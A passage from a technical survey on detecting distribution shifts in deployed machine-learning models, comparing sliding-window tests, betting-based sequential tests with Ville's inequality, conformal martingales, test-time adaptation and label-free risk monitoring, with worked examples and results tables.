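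| Window size *k* | Level of each test | Delay if scores rise by 0.25 | Delay if scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 269 | 14 |
| 20 | 1% | 176 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 118 | 50 |
| 100 | 5% | 124 | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 202 | 200 |

The best window size depends on how large the shift is, which the operator does not know. A window of 50 is a reasonable compromise here, but it takes more than three times as long as a window of 10 to detect the large shift.

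Jang and colleagues saw the same conflict when they distorted ImageNet photographs. With a window twice as large, their test took slightly longer to detect a sudden, complete shift, needing 210–250 inputs instead of 180–230. When only 40% of the inputs had shifted at first, the larger window sped up detection, from 560–900 inputs to 430–620. With the larger window, the test also kept raising alarms for a while after the shift had ended, because the window still contained shifted inputs.

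### What to compare each window with

If the operator compares each window with a fixed reference sample, the difference grows as a slow drift continues. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.05 from each window of 100 to the next. By the fifth window the total rise is 0.25, and a test against a known reference mean has 80% power. If the operator instead compares each window with the previous one, the difference is always 0.05, and each test has 10% power however far the scores have drifted.

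Comparing each window with the previous one is also less likely to detect a sudden shift, because the reference sample is only 100 inputs. Its power against the blur is 55%, as shown earlier, and only the first comparison after the shift can detect it, because in later comparisons both windows contain shifted inputs.

*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison for small networked devices with cameras. A device sends its most suspicious images from each batch of 64 to a server, which retrains the model continually. The server scores the new images and those from the previous batch, then compares the two cumulative distributions of scores with a permutation test at the 5% level. If the test raises an alarm, the server sends the device an updated model.

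The experiments used only abrupt shifts, such as sudden fog or noise, so they do not test the weakness against gradual drift. With CIFAR-10 images, the server detected 39 of 54 shifts and raised 35 false alarms in 755 unshifted batches. With photographs of house numbers, it detected 51 of 73 shifts and raised 47 false alarms in 997 unshifted batches. Both false alarm rates are about 5%, as intended. But since most batches were unshifted, nearly half of all alarms were false. The false alarms did little harm because each one only caused an unnecessary update, and the devices still received fewer than a tenth as many updates as they would have if they were updated after every batch. The same rate might be unacceptable if someone had to investigate every alarm.

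Some detectors add each new input to the reference sample. After a shift, the sample gradually fills with shifted inputs, which makes later ones look normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tested detectors of this kind that used the betting method described next. They could not detect a label shift present from the start. When the shift began a little later, they detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although accuracy had dropped by more than 10%.

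### Betting on one score at a time

Sequential tests based on betting don't require a window size, and they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that each new input's score will be unusual. If nothing has shifted, the bets are fair and the wealth is unlikely to grow much.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, bet on predictive entropy. In terms of the p-values used earlier, *p* is the share of reference inputs at least as uncertain as the new one. With a very large reference sample and no shift, *p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each input multiplies the wealth by

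$$1+\varepsilon\,(0.5-p).$$

The operator chooses ε, between −2 and 2, before seeing the input. The multiplier is above 1 if ε is positive and the input is more uncertain than the median reference input, or if ε is negative and the input is less uncertain. Without a shift, *p* averages 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1 for any ε.

Bar and colleagues learn ε from past inputs by gradient descent. A simpler rule is enough to show the arithmetic: start with ε = 0, then set it to four times the average of 0.5 − *p* over the inputs so far. Five invented inputs give:

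| Input | *p* | ε, set beforehand | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.54 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 2.55 |

The fourth input's uncertainty score was below the median, which reduced the wealth. The other inputs all scored above the median, but a wealth of 2.55 is only weak evidence of a shift. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

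If no shift occurs, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, by Ville's inequality. Suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let *q* be the probability that it ever does. The average final wealth is then at least 20*q*. Fair bets cannot raise the average above the initial 1, so *q* is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every input, for as long as the stream runs, without exceeding the 5% limit. For a 1% limit, the threshold is 100.

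The method combines the two approaches to monitoring by scoring inputs one at a time and using the wealth to combine all the scores into a test of the whole stream. The logarithm of the wealth is a sum with one term per input, like the likelihood ratio described earlier, except that the operator learns from the stream what to bet on. Against the blur, a bettor who used the best constant ε (about 0.8) from the start would reach a wealth of 20 after about 100 inputs, while one who has to learn ε takes longer.

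This bet can only detect a change in the average rank. If the scores spread out equally in both directions, the wins and losses cancel. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) add a second bet on whether scores fall near the middle or in the tails of the reference sample. They split the initial wealth equally between the two bets and raise the alarm based on their combined wealth. To trigger the alarm alone, one bet must then grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, a minor drawback given that the test can detect both kinds of change.

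### Errors in the reference sample

As with Fisher's method, chance errors in a shared reference sample affect every bet. With 200 reference inputs, the average rank is typically off by about 0.02. Betting on that error could raise the wealth to 20 after about 1,200 unshifted inputs, so the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* acknowledges this problem. It ranks each new score among 500 stored scores and calls its false alarm guarantee nominal. Its empirical check drew the unshifted streams from the same 500 scores, so the check could not reveal errors caused by an unrepresentative reference sample.

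The older remedy is to let the reference sample grow. In a conformal test martingale, the bettor ranks each score among all scores so far, including those from the stream. Without a shift, the resulting p-values are independent and exactly uniform, so Ville's inequality applies. The drawback is the contamination described above.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method by Shaer and colleagues that keeps the reference sample fixed and makes a deduction from every bet. The deduction covers the largest plausible error in the reference distribution. With the standard formula and 95% confidence, it is equivalent to a rank error of 0.096 for 200 reference inputs and 0.043 for 1,000. The blur changes the average rank by 0.07, so this bet cannot be expected to win with 200 reference inputs but can with 1,000. The 5% limit on false alarms applies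 only if the reference sample is one of the 95% for which the deduction is large enough. Over all reference samples, the guaranteed limit is 9.75%.

Kuang and Xia avoid the tax by calculating how the ranks depend on each other. A reference sample of *n* scores divides the line into *n* + 1 gaps. If $N_j$ of the first *t* − 1 inputs fell into gap *j*, the next one falls there with probability

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}$$

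when nothing has shifted. With four reference scores, each of the five gaps starts with a probability of 1/5. After one input has landed in a gap, that gap's probability rises to 2/6, because the gap is probably wider than average. Betting against these probabilities instead of uniform ones gives a true 5% limit for any sample size.

In simulations, Kuang and Xia's bet on average rank reached 80% detection sooner than the taxed method in every setting they took from Shaer and colleagues. The signal shrinks as the stream continues. With 1,000 reference inputs and a shift from the start, the expected payoff halves by the 1,000th input, because the method increasingly treats the unusual ranks as a product of the reference sample. They also prove that any method that works without assumptions about *P* has limited power when the number of reference inputs is fixed.

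### Shifts that come late

Before a shift, every bet risks money but gains nothing on average. A bettor who kept ε at 0.8 through 4,000 unshifted inputs would typically need nearly 4,000 shifted ones to win back the losses. Adaptive bettors lose less, but Liu and colleagues found that the taxed method's median delay still grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unshifted inputs.

Their solution divides the initial wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor keeps its share until its starting time, so one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. But its share is small, and must grow by an extra factor of roughly $t_0$ if the shift comes after $t_0$ inputs. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of $t_0$. For the blur after 4,000 inputs, the delay is roughly 400 inputs if the bettor knows the best ε and the reference distribution.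 In experiments with simulated data and distorted ImageNet photographs, the method detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 inputs two to five times faster than earlier betting methods did.

Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this logarithmic growth for all $t_0$. Jang and colleagues' objection is therefore partly right, because such a limit makes late shifts slower to detect, but the slowdown is much milder than with the shrinking levels $\alpha_t$.

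An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead control the average time until the first one, called the average run length. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the wealth that bettors would have if one had started betting at each past time step, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *c*. Without a shift, the alarm takes at least *c* inputs on average. A false alarm will usually occur eventually, but the threshold does not have to rise as the stream grows.

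### Betting while the model adapts

Bar and colleagues use the bets to adapt the model as well as to detect shifts. In test-time adaptation, a model updates some of its weights during use, without labels. Many methods do this by reducing the entropy of the model's predictions, which can make the model overconfident or lead it to predict the same class every time. Bar and colleagues instead use the current bet to estimate what the entropy of each prediction would have been without the shift, then update the model to bring its entropy closer to that estimate.

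On ImageNet photographs with the most severe distortions, this raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best competing method. With ResNet50 the lead was negligible (38.9% against 38.6%). On undistorted photographs, ε stayed near zero and the model barely changed.

These results measure accuracy, not alarm delay. Adaptation also limits how much the wealth grows, because it moves the entropies back towards their original distribution. An operator who wants an alarm too should therefore run a second test on the unadapted model. Bar and colleagues treat the estimated reference distribution as known, so the errors described above could invalidate the false alarm limit. They acknowledge that a label shift might trigger unnecessary adaptation.

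*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid alarms for mild shifts. Its main test bets on the model's errors, so it needs labels. A second betting test uses only the inputs. When the second test detects a covariate shift, a domain classifier estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, and the main test weights the reference inputs to match. The main test then raises an alarm only if the reweighting fails to explain the change or the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

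In an experiment on medical spending, the shift came after 500 inputs and did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. An ordinary conformal test martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted version did not.

The next table gives the average delay, in inputs, in detecting harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. The first two methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two had an average run length of 20,000 inputs. "Risk tracking" is Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which monitors the error rate directly.

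| Data | Weighted betting, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | Weighted betting, run length | Risk tracking, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Betting detected the change three to five times faster under the strict limit. Under the weaker one, its delay was about a quarter shorter for superconductors, slightly shorter for medical spending, and no shorter for bicycle rentals. Unweighted betting was about as fast as weighted betting, so the weights helped avoid unnecessary alarms rather than speed up detection. An operator without labels cannot expect these delays, because a change in the labels alone does not alter the inputs. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem, which had omitted a condition needed for independent p-values, but they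 report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that research on these tests has concentrated on proving that they control false alarms, and that few studies have systematically examined their power or detection delay.

### Tracking errors without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) look for harmful shifts by training a second model to predict the size of the original model's error on each input. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a threshold on the predicted error above which most inputs really have large errors. After deployment, they track the share of inputs above the threshold with a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true value at all times simultaneously with a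 chosen probability. They raise an alarm when the range's lower end exceeds the original share of high-error inputs plus a tolerance.

The second model can be quite inaccurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in error, yet the flags still caught 40% to 90% of the high-error inputs under shift. Usually less than a quarter of the flags were wrong, though sometimes as many as 40% were.

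The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that inputs flagged despite a low error do not become more common, on average, than they were before deployment. An operator cannot check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, though a shift towards unfamiliar but easy inputs could still break the assumption. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also builds label-free alarms on confidence sequences, using the share of inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

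Amoukou and colleagues and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both test the average since deployment began, so late shifts are slow to detect. Suppose the share of high-error inputs rises from 5% to 15% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. Even if every error is known, the average takes 250 inputs to reach 7% when the shift comes after 1,000 inputs, and 2,500 when it comes after 10,000. Restarting the average every week would shorten the delay, but each restart begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.
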